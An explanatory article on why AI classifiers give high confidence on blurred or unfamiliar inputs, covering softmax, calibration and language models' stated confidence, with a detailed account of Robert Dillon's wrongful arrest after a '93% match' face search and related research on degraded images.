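# Confident AI outputs on degraded or unfamiliar inputs, and the people who act on them

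## How a model can be confident about an input it cannot read

Many of the AI systems people consult at work are classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as a photograph, scan or sentence, to one item on a fixed list of answers. Hospitals use them to look for disease in images, schools to look for guns in camera footage, and social media companies to find pictures that break their rules. A classifier usually also returns a confidence score, a percentage that looks like the chance that its answer is right. People can read the score that way only if somebody has checked it against how often the answers are right. (Face-search software instead returns a similarity score, which measures how alike two images are.) On clear inputs like those the developers collected, the percentage is often close to the true chance, or the developers can adjust it to be. On a blurred, strange or empty input,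 the program still returns an answer and a percentage, which may be just as high.

### Degraded, unfamiliar and missing inputs

Suppose a phone app names trees from photographs of leaves, and its developers trained it on oak, ash and beech. A walker photographs an ash leaf at dusk with an unsteady hand. The picture is a degraded input of a familiar kind. The right answer is on the app's list, but blur and poor light have removed some of the detail that separates ash from the other two. Another walker photographs a maple leaf, or a glove. The picture may be sharp, but no answer on the list is correct. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution input, one that differs from the data on which the developers trained and tested the model. A third walker leaves a thumb over the lens, and the app receives a black rectangle. The input is missing, but the software has no way to represent that. The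 black rectangle is a grid of pixels, each with a value, and the app processes it like any other picture.

The distinction matters mainly because the problems have different remedies. A second photograph in daylight helps with the blurred ash leaf but not the maple. The categories overlap, though. With enough blur, a degraded picture is effectively missing, and a blurred picture is also out-of-distribution if the developers used only sharp photographs. The broader term is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. It covers all of these cases and subtler changes, such as a hospital buying a new brand of scanner.

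### Why the percentages always add up to 100

Inside the app, a neural network turns the pixels into one raw score for each tree. The raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and have no unit. A last step, the softmax function, converts them into percentages. With *K* possible answers and raw scores *z*, the share that goes to answer *k* is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

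where *e* is about 2.718. Say a picture produces raw scores of 8 for ash, 2 for oak and 1 for beech. Then *e*⁸ is about 2,981, *e*² about 7.4 and *e*¹ about 2.7, which makes 2,991 in all. Ash receives 2,981 / 2,991, or 99.7%. Oak gets about 0.2% and beech 0.1%.

The shares always sum to 100%, so the formula has no place for "none of these" or "cannot tell". Oak, ash and beech split the full 100% even when the picture shows a glove or a black rectangle. Softmax also uses only the differences between the raw scores, so −92, −98 and −99 give exactly the same percentages as 8, 2 and 1. Low scores overall may indicate that the picture resembles no tree at all, but softmax discards that information. At best, the 99.7% means that if the picture shows one of these three trees, it is almost certainly ash, which is less than the walker wants to know.

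A developer can add a fourth answer, "something else", to a model that identifies three species of tree, but then has to provide training examples for it. No collection of examples can cover everything that isn't one of those three species.

### Confidence far from the training data

Softmax allows low percentages on a strange picture. It could give each of the three trees a third, which is the closest its output can come to indicating doubt. But in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common type of network tends to give one class a high percentage on such inputs.

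A ReLU network consists of units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score follows a straight line as the input changes. If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region it never leaves, because there are only finitely many. From there the raw scores follow lines with different slopes, so the top score's lead grows without limit and softmax gives that answer a share approaching 100%. For example, raw scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 give the leading answer 49%. If the input is multiplied by ten, the scores become 8, 2 and 1 (ignoring constant terms) and the same answer gets 99.7%, although the input is no more like an ash leaf than before.

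The theorem applies to images only indirectly, as Hein and colleagues point out, because pixels have a maximum brightness and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Their experiments suggest that networks can still be overconfident within that limit. They multiplied random noise until a network gave 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. For four networks with ordinary training, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received confidence above 95%. Those images were built to mislead, so a test on ordinary photographs is more informative. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, averaged 95% confidence on CIFAR-10 test pictures and 80% on photographs of house numbers, where none of its ten answers could be right.

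As a remedy, they also tried including noise images in training and penalising any answer to these other than an even spread across the classes. Average confidence on the house numbers fell to 26%, without reducing accuracy, but it stayed at 76% on a different collection of everyday photographs, whose classes the network had never learned. Unfamiliar inputs that look like familiar ones are harder to handle, and they are probably also the ones that people send by mistake.

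Later work suggests that the theorem is more of a worst case than a general rule. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, roughly the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. That usually means lower confidence, though how low depends on the training data. If 90% of the app's training pictures were ash, the best blind guess is "ash, 90%". Many newer networks also contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales internal values to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) offers a proof that a single such step keeps the output stable far from the training data. This stops the runaway growth, but the percentage can still be high, because raw scores of 8, 2 and 1 are stable and still give a high percentage for the top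 answer.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers rather than of any single answer, and measuring it requires inputs for which someone knows the correct answer.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set it out as follows. Sort the answers into bins by confidence. In each bin *m*, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight according to the number of answers in it:

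$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here is the calculation for 100 invented answers from the tree app.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap (points) | Weighted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 55% | 5 | 1 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 3 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 84% | 12 | 6 |

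The weighted gaps add up to 10 points, an expected calibration error of 0.10. Every gap here reflects overconfidence, but the measure ignores direction, so a model that was underconfident by the same amounts would get the same score. The score also depends on where the bins begin and end. A more serious problem for degraded inputs is that the score is an average over whatever pictures the testers used. If they tested fifty blurred photographs along with ten thousand sharp ones, the model could be wrong about every blurred one at 99% confidence and the score would barely change.

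Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated. Training seems to be part of the reason. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident in those classifications, and large networks have the capacity to keep doing this. One network in the study had a calibration error of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in a hundred classes.

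Their fix, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature, before softmax. At temperature 2 the scores 8, 2 and 1 become 4, 1 and 0.5, and the share of ash falls from 99.7% to 92.6%. The answers stay in the same order, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled examples kept out of training. On CIFAR-100 this adjustment cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

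The method assumes, as the paper states, that the examples used for tuning and the inputs that come later are drawn from the same distribution. The temperature is chosen to suit the tuning pictures as a whole. If those are sharp pictures of leaves in daylight, the right value might be 2. For leaves photographed at dusk it might be 5, which would put ash at 65%, but you can't learn that from daylight pictures, however many you have. A fixed temperature also can't prevent the effect in the theorem on ReLU networks, because halving the raw scores only means that the input has to lie twice as far out to reach the same confidence.

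### What happens to calibration when the inputs change

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reported an early large test. It treated degraded versions of known classes separately from wholly unfamiliar inputs, for which every answer is wrong and the best a model can do is give low confidence. The degraded images had 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew. In the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 distortions, the calibration error was at least 0.288 for the untreated network, 0.180 after temperature scaling and 0.110 for an ensemble, which averages the answers of ten separately trained networks. On data about advertisement clicks, temperature scaling raised the typical error from 0.097 to 0.113.

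Ensembles did best on most of the tests but were still far from safe. One trial mixed DNA from ten known classes of bacteria with DNA from sixty unknown ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of 90% or more were right.

Image models have improved since then, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), which compared three newer designs with three older ones, found the newer ones underconfident on familiar pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094, mostly from underconfidence. As the researchers corrupted the pictures, accuracy fell faster than confidence. This partly offset the underconfidence, so calibration improved while the answers got worse. Temperature scaling corrects the underconfidence on clean pictures (ConvNeXt's error drops to 0.016), but that underconfidence is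 then no longer there to offset the fall in accuracy on corrupted ones. For EVA, another of the newer models, calibration error at the strongest level of corruption was 0.034 higher with scaling than without it.

The steadiness of these models did not carry over when Hekler and colleagues retrained the designs on photographs of skin lesions, and calibration again worsened along with accuracy. They suspect that the steadiness comes from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures, which the models lacked for medical images.

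Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested real changes in data rather than artificial ones, including new mammography scanners, different hospitals and different staining of tissue samples. Across eight tasks and 420 models, classifiers that started from a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data) were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For single models, adding unrelated pictures (photographs of textures) to the tuning set also made confidence more reliable after a shift, but often worsened calibration on familiar data. For ensembles, it tended to make confidence less reliable. A hospital that adds such pictures when tuning a single model may therefore get more reliable percentages on unfamiliar scans but less reliable ones on its usual scans.

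*Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026) tested foundation models on satellite images with simulated cloud. At a moderate level of cloud, temperature scaling again failed to reduce average calibration error, which went from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on satellite data and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose models. The cloud was artificial and the researchers did not retrain the networks, so full retraining might do better. As things stand, good calibration on clean test data is not evidence of good calibration on cloudy images, even for recent models.

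### Confidence stated in words

When users of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude want to know how sure the model is, they usually just ask it. A reply such as "about 90%" is generated text like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do.

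The models may contain more information about their own accuracy than this suggests. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that well-calibrated information about accuracy can be read from the internal values of the models it examined, but that the confidence they state in words is almost unrelated to it. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from two small models answering questions about realistically degraded images. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked simply for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

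Larger models do better, but unevenly. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to 11 models and found an average stated confidence of 88%, against 79% correct. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For the narrowest margin, they stated 34.2% on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. Since a degraded input makes an easy question hard, this pattern implies overconfidence on degraded inputs.

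ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so that lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% earns 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 0.103, level with a human volunteer at 0.105, and five of the 15 did worse than the random guesser. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and one of the newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, came last with 0.367. On questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, the models mostly fell back to 25%, as they should. Flash-Lite's overconfidence was concentrated on questions that look answerable. A blurred photograph that still looks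 like a photograph of something is probably closer to those.

Newer and stronger models than these still misjudge their abilities on unfamiliar problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 test in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%. It resolved nine, or 10.3%, which is a remarkable mathematical achievement but far below the forecast. The design exaggerates the gap somewhat, since a model that picks the problems it rates highly will tend to pick ones it has overrated. The forecasts were still somewhat informative, as the model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. A score can be useful for ranking cases and still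 be badly wrong as a probability, and people who see only the number cannot tell which use it supports.

None of these three tests used degraded pictures. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work that found models that read images severely overconfident when they state their confidence in words, and describes the effect of model size on stated confidence as contested.

### From the input to the action

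A wrong confidence percentage does harm only when a person or an unattended machine acts on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: overlooking a problem because the system failed to flag it, and following wrong advice. The bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether anyone holds the person accountable.

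Agreement with a wrong answer isn't enough to show automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathologists' use of AI, credits the concept to Mosier and Skitka and describes a stricter test. The experimenter records a person's judgment, then shows the machine's advice and counts the cases in which the person abandons a correct judgment for an incorrect suggestion.

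The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of this bias. But an overseer who is aware of it, and has only the same blurred picture that the model had, still has nothing to check the model's answer against.

Whether an error has consequences therefore depends on a chain of steps that includes the model. Suppose a town council uses the tree app to find diseased ash trees for felling. The input is a photograph of a maple leaf taken at dusk. The app could have rejected it and asked for another. The score is 99.7% for ash, which better calibration might have lowered. The developers decide the presentation, so the screen may show the percentage, a list of alternatives, or only the word "ash" in red. A surveyor then makes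 the human check, either by walking to the tree or by glancing at the same photograph. The action is the order to the felling crew, which the council could have made conditional on other evidence, such as its planting records. Once somebody notices the mistake, correction depends on how quickly the news reaches a person with the authority to call off the crew.

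## The arrest of Robert Dillon on a "93% match"

Police in Florida took similar steps with a face search, in which software compares a picture of an unknown person with a large collection of identified photographs. In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Dillon says he had never been to the town. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later. In June 2026 he sued, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

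Most of what follows comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which Dillon's lawyers filed in July. It contains one side's allegations, not findings. Some parts quote police records, while others are alleged "upon information and belief", which means the lawyers think they are true but lack direct proof. The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said they could not comment (Hipos and Yu, *Man sues law enforcement*, 2026).

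### From a photographed screen to a name

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer watched the restaurant's surveillance video and, the lawyers believe, took two photographs of the screen with his phone. In them, the man's face is partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Photographing a screen also adds glare and distorts colour, which makes the image worse than the video itself. Copying the video file would have avoided this.

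Officer Scott O'Connell took over the case a week later. The manager who had been on duty told him that the man was a "regular customer" whom she had seen several times, so older footage might have shown his face more clearly. The man had also collected food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered through an app, which would normally hold a phone number, an email address or payment details. As far as Dillon's lawyers know, the police never asked for the older footage or the order records. Instead, O'Connell sent a bulletin with pictures of the man to neighbouring agencies.

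Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through a face search and emailed O'Connell on 15 December. O'Connell's notes describe the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The complaint alleges that in the email Walters neither warned about the quality of the pictures nor said how many other faces the search had returned or what their scores were.

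The amended complaint does not name the system Walters used. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* identifies it as FACESNXT, though the article mistakenly calls Dillon "Richard" and dates his arrest to 2023. FACESNXT is the newer version of FACES, a database the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across Florida. A 2015 training presentation lists "off axis" framing and "non-uniform lighting" among the faults that make a picture unsuitable. According to the lawsuit, the pictures of the man in the restaurant had both faults.

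### What the 93% measures

A face search begins with the probe image, a picture of the unknown person. The software finds the face, may resize or enhance it, and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that represents it. Developers train the software so that two photographs of the same person usually produce similar templates. The system already has a template for every image in its gallery, the collection it searches, which often consists of police mugshots and driving-licence photographs. It calculates a similarity score between the probe and each gallery image, then returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring faces. Depending on the settings, that list can contain dozens or even hundreds of people.

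Some products express the score as a percentage and others as a number from 0 to 1,000. A score of 93% is a point on a scale that the developer chose, so it may not mean the same thing in two different products.

The score cannot be the probability that two pictures show the same person, because that probability depends on more than how similar the pictures are. Dillon's photograph would have received the same score in a gallery of a thousand faces as in one of forty million, and whether or not the culprit was in the gallery. If he was not, every candidate was innocent, whatever the scores. The tree app in the previous section had to divide 100% among its three trees even when the picture showed a glove. Similarly, a face search can only return people who are in its gallery. An agency can set a threshold, a minimum score below which the system returns nobody, but a close enough lookalike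 will pass it.

Poor pictures make this worse by removing the details that distinguish similar people (a later section covers experiments that measured the effect). According to guidance from a US forensic standards body, quoted in the complaint, current systems generally work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and the lower end is suitable only in ideal conditions. Dillon's lawyers believe the probe image fell below the minimum standard for eye distance, lighting and resolution.

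### Innocent matches in a large gallery

A calculation shows how much the size of the gallery matters. It is illustrative, as nobody has published the settings for this search. FACES held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose that the threshold is strict enough that only one in a million comparisons between different people passes it. This false-match rate sounds negligible, but a single search makes 38.5 million comparisons:

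$$38{,}500{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 38.5$$

On average, then, about 38 images of innocent people pass. Suppose also that there is a 45% chance that the culprit is in the gallery and that his photograph passes too. When it does, an officer who picks at random from the images above the threshold has about a 1 in 39 chance of choosing him. When it doesn't, the officer has no chance at all. Overall, the pick is right about 1% of the time:

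$$0.45 \times \frac{1}{39.5} \approx 0.011$$

If the gallery held only a thousand images and everything else stayed the same, about one search in a thousand would match an innocent person, and nearly every match would be the culprit. The same score can be almost worthless as evidence when the gallery is much larger.

In practice an officer would probably look at the top-ranked face, which is a much better choice than a random one. Two photographs of the same person usually score higher than photographs of two people who look alike, so the culprit tends to be near the top if he is on the list. If he comes first in 90% of the searches that find him, the top-ranked face is his in about 40% of all searches (0.45 × 0.9). It can't be his in more than 45%, because in the other 55% everyone on the list is innocent. With a bad probe image, the culprit's own photograph loses much of its advantage over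 the lookalikes. If he came first in only 20% of the searches that found him, the top-ranked face would be his in 9% of all searches.

The rest of the candidate list would help an officer judge which of these situations applied. A 93 followed by a 70 is more persuasive than a 93 followed by a 92.9 and a 92.7. Dillon's lawyers say there is no indication that O'Connell asked for the list, the other scores or an assessment of the picture.

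The manager's remark would have helped even more. Lookalikes from a statewide gallery would be scattered across Florida, and few would live close enough to be regulars at one particular McDonald's. Her remark was therefore strong evidence that the culprit was not a man who lived 300 miles away, and O'Connell had heard it five weeks before Walters's email arrived.

### A denial, a plate search and a line-up

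O'Connell phoned Dillon the afternoon he received the email. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell said he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the surveillance footage and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. He agreed to cooperate if the local police came to his home. According to the complaint, O'Connell left the call out of the investigation file. Pictures this poor might not have shown a scar, but the complaint alleges that O'Connell never checked.

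On 9 January 2024 O'Connell asked for records from automatic licence-plate readers, cameras that log passing vehicles. On 12 January an analyst searched the records for the day of the incident and the days before and after. The cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's two vehicles anywhere in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach. This did not clear him, because he could have travelled in another car or on roads without cameras. But neither this search nor O'Connell's earlier search of local police records, which had found no previous contact with Dillon, relied on anyone's appearance, and neither supported the match.

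By then the police had held a photo line-up. On 10 January, more than two months after the incident, an officer showed the manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. She chose Dillon's and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The manager had been busy on the night of the incident and had not seen or heard everything the man said to the girl, though she said she knew him from earlier visits.

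### Why the line-up repeated the error

A line-up can be good evidence when the police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his appearance, such as a fingerprint. They place his photograph among "fillers", pictures of people who look roughly like him and whom they know to be innocent. If the suspect is also innocent, he is no more likely than the fillers to resemble the culprit, so a witness who picks someone from a fair line-up of six will pick him about one time in six. If the witness picks the suspect, that is therefore a real reason to think he is guilty.

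Dillon was in the line-up because software had found that he resembled the man in the video. The police would then have chosen fillers who looked like Dillon, so the fillers probably looked less like the man in the video than he did. A witness looking for the man she remembered would be drawn to Dillon's photograph whether he was guilty or not. Showing all six pictures together, as the officer did at the end, also made it easier to pick the closest likeness instead of asking whether any of them was the right man.

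Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that before the line-up there is a 40% chance that the suspect is guilty, as with the top-ranked face above, and that the witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time. An innocent suspect in an ordinary line-up might be picked 13% of the time, which is a sixth of 80%. In that case, the witness's choice raises the chance of guilt from 40% to 80%. An innocent lookalike might be picked 60% of the time, and then the chance of guilt after the line-up is

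$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.6} \approx 0.47$$

So the identification that would have doubled the chance of guilt in an ordinary case raises it by only seven points here.

The ACLU's lawyers argue that such an identification "merely repeats" the result of the search. That is slightly too strong, because the manager could have rejected all six photographs, which would have been useful evidence in Dillon's favour. But the more closely a suspect resembles the culprit, the less a positive identification adds. Her certainty doesn't change this, because a witness can be just as sure about an innocent man who looks very much like the culprit.

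### The warrant, the arrest and the dropped charges

The case record has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024. On 31 July O'Connell sent a warrant request to the local prosecutors, the State Attorney's Office. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Before issuing an arrest warrant, a judge has to find probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the crime. The table lists what O'Connell knew by then, according to the complaint, and whether he told the judge.

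| What O'Connell knew | Bearing on Dillon's guilt | In the warrant application? |
|---|---|---|
| The "93% match" | For, but weak without the other scores | Yes |
| The manager's choice in the line-up | For, but not independent of the search | Yes |
| The man was a regular customer | Strongly against, given where Dillon lived | No |
| Dillon lived more than 300 miles away | Against | No |
| The plate readers had not recorded his vehicles | Somewhat against | No |
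| Dillon denied it and described his scar | Against, if the pictures were clear enough to check | No |
| The probe images were poor | Weakened the match | No |

The application also said the manager had picked the "same subject" whom Walters had identified by facial recognition. A judge who did not know how the line-up had come about would have taken this for two separate identifications.

A deputy from Lee County arrested Dillon at his home on the evening of 26 August. When Dillon and his wife protested, the deputy said it was not his office's investigation and that "it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in custody, and he borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest (the complaint gives 69, which does not match its own dates). Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks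 lawsuit from Florida man*, citing a local news report, says prosecutors cleared him after he sent them text messages showing that he had worked a normal day on the date of the crime. If O'Connell had asked for such messages on the phone in December 2023, the case might have ended then.

Removing the arrest from Dillon's record took nearly a year. He also lost about a month of work during what the complaint describes as the most profitable part of the stone crab season. His lawyers believe that his photographs are still in the gallery, so another search could return them.

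### Other arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed and held him for about thirty hours. A face search using two algorithms had produced 486 candidates, and his old driving-licence photograph was ninth on one of the lists. Here too, the police put his photograph in a line-up, and the witness picked it. The surveillance picture was poor, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* prints it beside the photograph of Williams.

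Police have wrongly arrested people who lived far from the crime. In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained after a face search. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, names Lipps and Dillon among four people arrested for crimes far from home, apparently without police having checked their whereabouts. In England, police arrested Alvi Choudhury after a face search wrongly linked him to a burglary about 100 miles from his home.

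Another of the four is Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The bank investigator told police in one county that facial recognition had produced the name, without saying who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that the suspect had been "recognized", so they could not know that the identification came from software, let alone how good the picture was. The only confirmation Yu and Wessler report is that detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked similar. This has the same weakness as the line-up, since a search that returns an innocent person will normally return someone who looks like the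 suspect.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had faced a similar dispute before. In 2015, according to the ACLU's complaint, one of its analysts sent detectives the name of Willie Allen Lynch as the likely culprit in a fifty-dollar drug deal, although the system had given the match a low score. The analyst later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. In March 2026, after Dillon's case had collapsed, another search by the office led to the arrest of Jalil Richardson for a car theft that happened while he was at work in North Carolina. The office had described the result as an "85% match" and followed it with a line-up. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job and his home.

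Published counts of wrongful arrests in the United States vary. The Federation of American Scientists gives at least nine as of March 2026. Yu and Wessler listed fourteen in April, and the July complaint adds Richardson to the same list, for a total of fifteen. *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (Minor, 2026) attributes a figure of more than two dozen to Dillon's attorneys, but their own complaint does not support it. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported what appears to be an additional case, also in Jacksonville, of a 38-year-old identified only as "Nick".

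These counts include only cases that became public. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took over three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took almost five. Some people may never learn that a face search led the police to them, so the true number is probably higher. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches led to arrests of the right person.

Most of the people on these lists are Black, though Dillon is white. Tests have found higher false-match rates for several groups, including people of colour and women, but Biometric Update notes that the differences are now very small in the top-ranked algorithms. Smaller differences would make the errors fairer, but a large gallery would still contain lookalikes for almost everyone.

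### Misuse of a lead

Police respond to cases like these by saying that the search only supplies a lead and that officers who treat it as proof are at fault. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, a defendant in the original lawsuit but not in the amended one, told Hipos and Yu that results are "never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. It said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause "solely" from a search result, and that the officer is liable for doing so. It has also called the arrest "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if anyone offered a face-search result as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. The companies that make the software apparently take a similar position. Nathan Wessler,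 one of the ACLU's lawyers, told CBS News that they have themselves explained that it cannot produce matches.

Much of this is right. A search that returns a lookalike has done what its developers designed it to do, and the order records, Dillon's address or his text messages could each have stopped the case. But O'Connell relied on the line-up as well as the search. Under the Jacksonville Beach police policy, officers had to make their own "identity determination" and could not act only on the system's results. The policy did not specify what other evidence they needed, or warn that a line-up built around a search result is not independent of it, so an officer could follow it fully and still arrest the wrong man.

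The argument also places the misuse too late in the process. If the complaint is accurate, the email from the sheriff's office already contained the words "93% match", one name and no warning, so O'Connell did not turn a list of candidates into a match himself. Training might have led him to question the figure, but he could not have reconstructed the missing candidates and scores from it.

The Jacksonville Beach police have said that the State Attorney's Office alone decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. But the prosecutors and the judge relied on an application that, according to the complaint, left out nearly everything in Dillon's favour. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face search followed by a line-up. That rule would have required O'Connell to find other evidence before he asked for the warrant.

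## Experiments on blurred faces, face search and human checking

To measure how much a poor picture contributes to face search errors, researchers blur or shrink clear photographs of people whose identities they know, search a gallery with them and count the errors. Robert Dillon's case cannot show how much the picture contributed, because nobody can rerun the search that led to him with a better picture of the man in the restaurant. Other experiments test the people whose job is to catch face search errors.

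### Blur and the top-ranked face

In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) tested three open-source face recognition programs on a research collection of about 127,000 police mugshots. Each person's latest picture was the probe, and the older ones went into the gallery. The researchers measured how often the top-ranked face belonged to someone else, which was rare with the original mugshots. They then blurred the probes in five steps and, in a separate test, shrank them from 224 pixels across to as few as 28.

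Mild damage had little effect on the programs' accuracy, but beyond a certain point errors rose sharply. With the strongest blur, a program called ArcFace ranked the wrong person first for more than 1% of the women. With images 28 pixels across, it did so for more than 10%. The gap between women and men was much larger than the gap between Black and white people. All three programs followed the same pattern, although two were trained with methods designed to take image quality into account.

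The errors occurred because blur lowered the similarity score of the person's own photograph but barely changed that of the most similar stranger, so in some searches the stranger scored higher. Bhatta and colleagues measured a much milder effect than the previous section assumed for a bad probe, but their test was also easier than a police search. Florida's gallery is about 300 times the size of their whole collection, so it contains closer lookalikes. They damaged the pictures in only one way at a time, and they had already located and straightened the faces. Everyone they searched for also had another photograph in the gallery, which police cannot count on.

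### Searches that can return nobody

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) reached what looks like the opposite result. They generated 50,000 synthetic faces with a neural network, so they could turn the same head by small degrees without photographing anyone. From these they drew a gallery of 167 faces and 167 probes, 83 of which had a counterpart in the gallery. They varied one property of the probes at a time (contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose or resolution) and repeated the whole procedure 256 times with new samples. They too used ArcFace, but their search returned every face above a fixed threshold, or none if no face reached it.

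False positives were most common when the pictures were close to their original quality and generally became rarer as the pictures got worse, although low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many. Misses, in which the software failed to return a person who was in the gallery, became more common as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. The highest miss rate was about twenty times the highest false-positive rate. False positives were more frequent for Black people, especially Black women, though this gap narrowed as the pictures deteriorated. Cuellar and colleagues write in their discussion that both kinds of error increase with degradation, but their results support this mainly for misses.

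The two studies are compatible, because a ranked list always has somebody at the top unless a threshold removes every candidate. The table shows invented scores for a culprit and his closest lookalike in a gallery, with a threshold of 0.50.

| Probe image | Culprit's score | Lookalike's score | With a threshold, the search returns | In a ranked list, first place goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.80 | 0.52 | Both men | The culprit |
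| Blurred | 0.56 | 0.48 | The culprit | The culprit |
| Very blurred | 0.41 | 0.45 | Nobody | The lookalike |

The innocent man passes the threshold only when the picture is sharp, but he comes first in the ranked list only when it is very blurred. A threshold therefore works as a crude form of abstention, because the system returns no match when no score is high enough. An agency loses that protection if it lowers the threshold or switches it off to get more leads.

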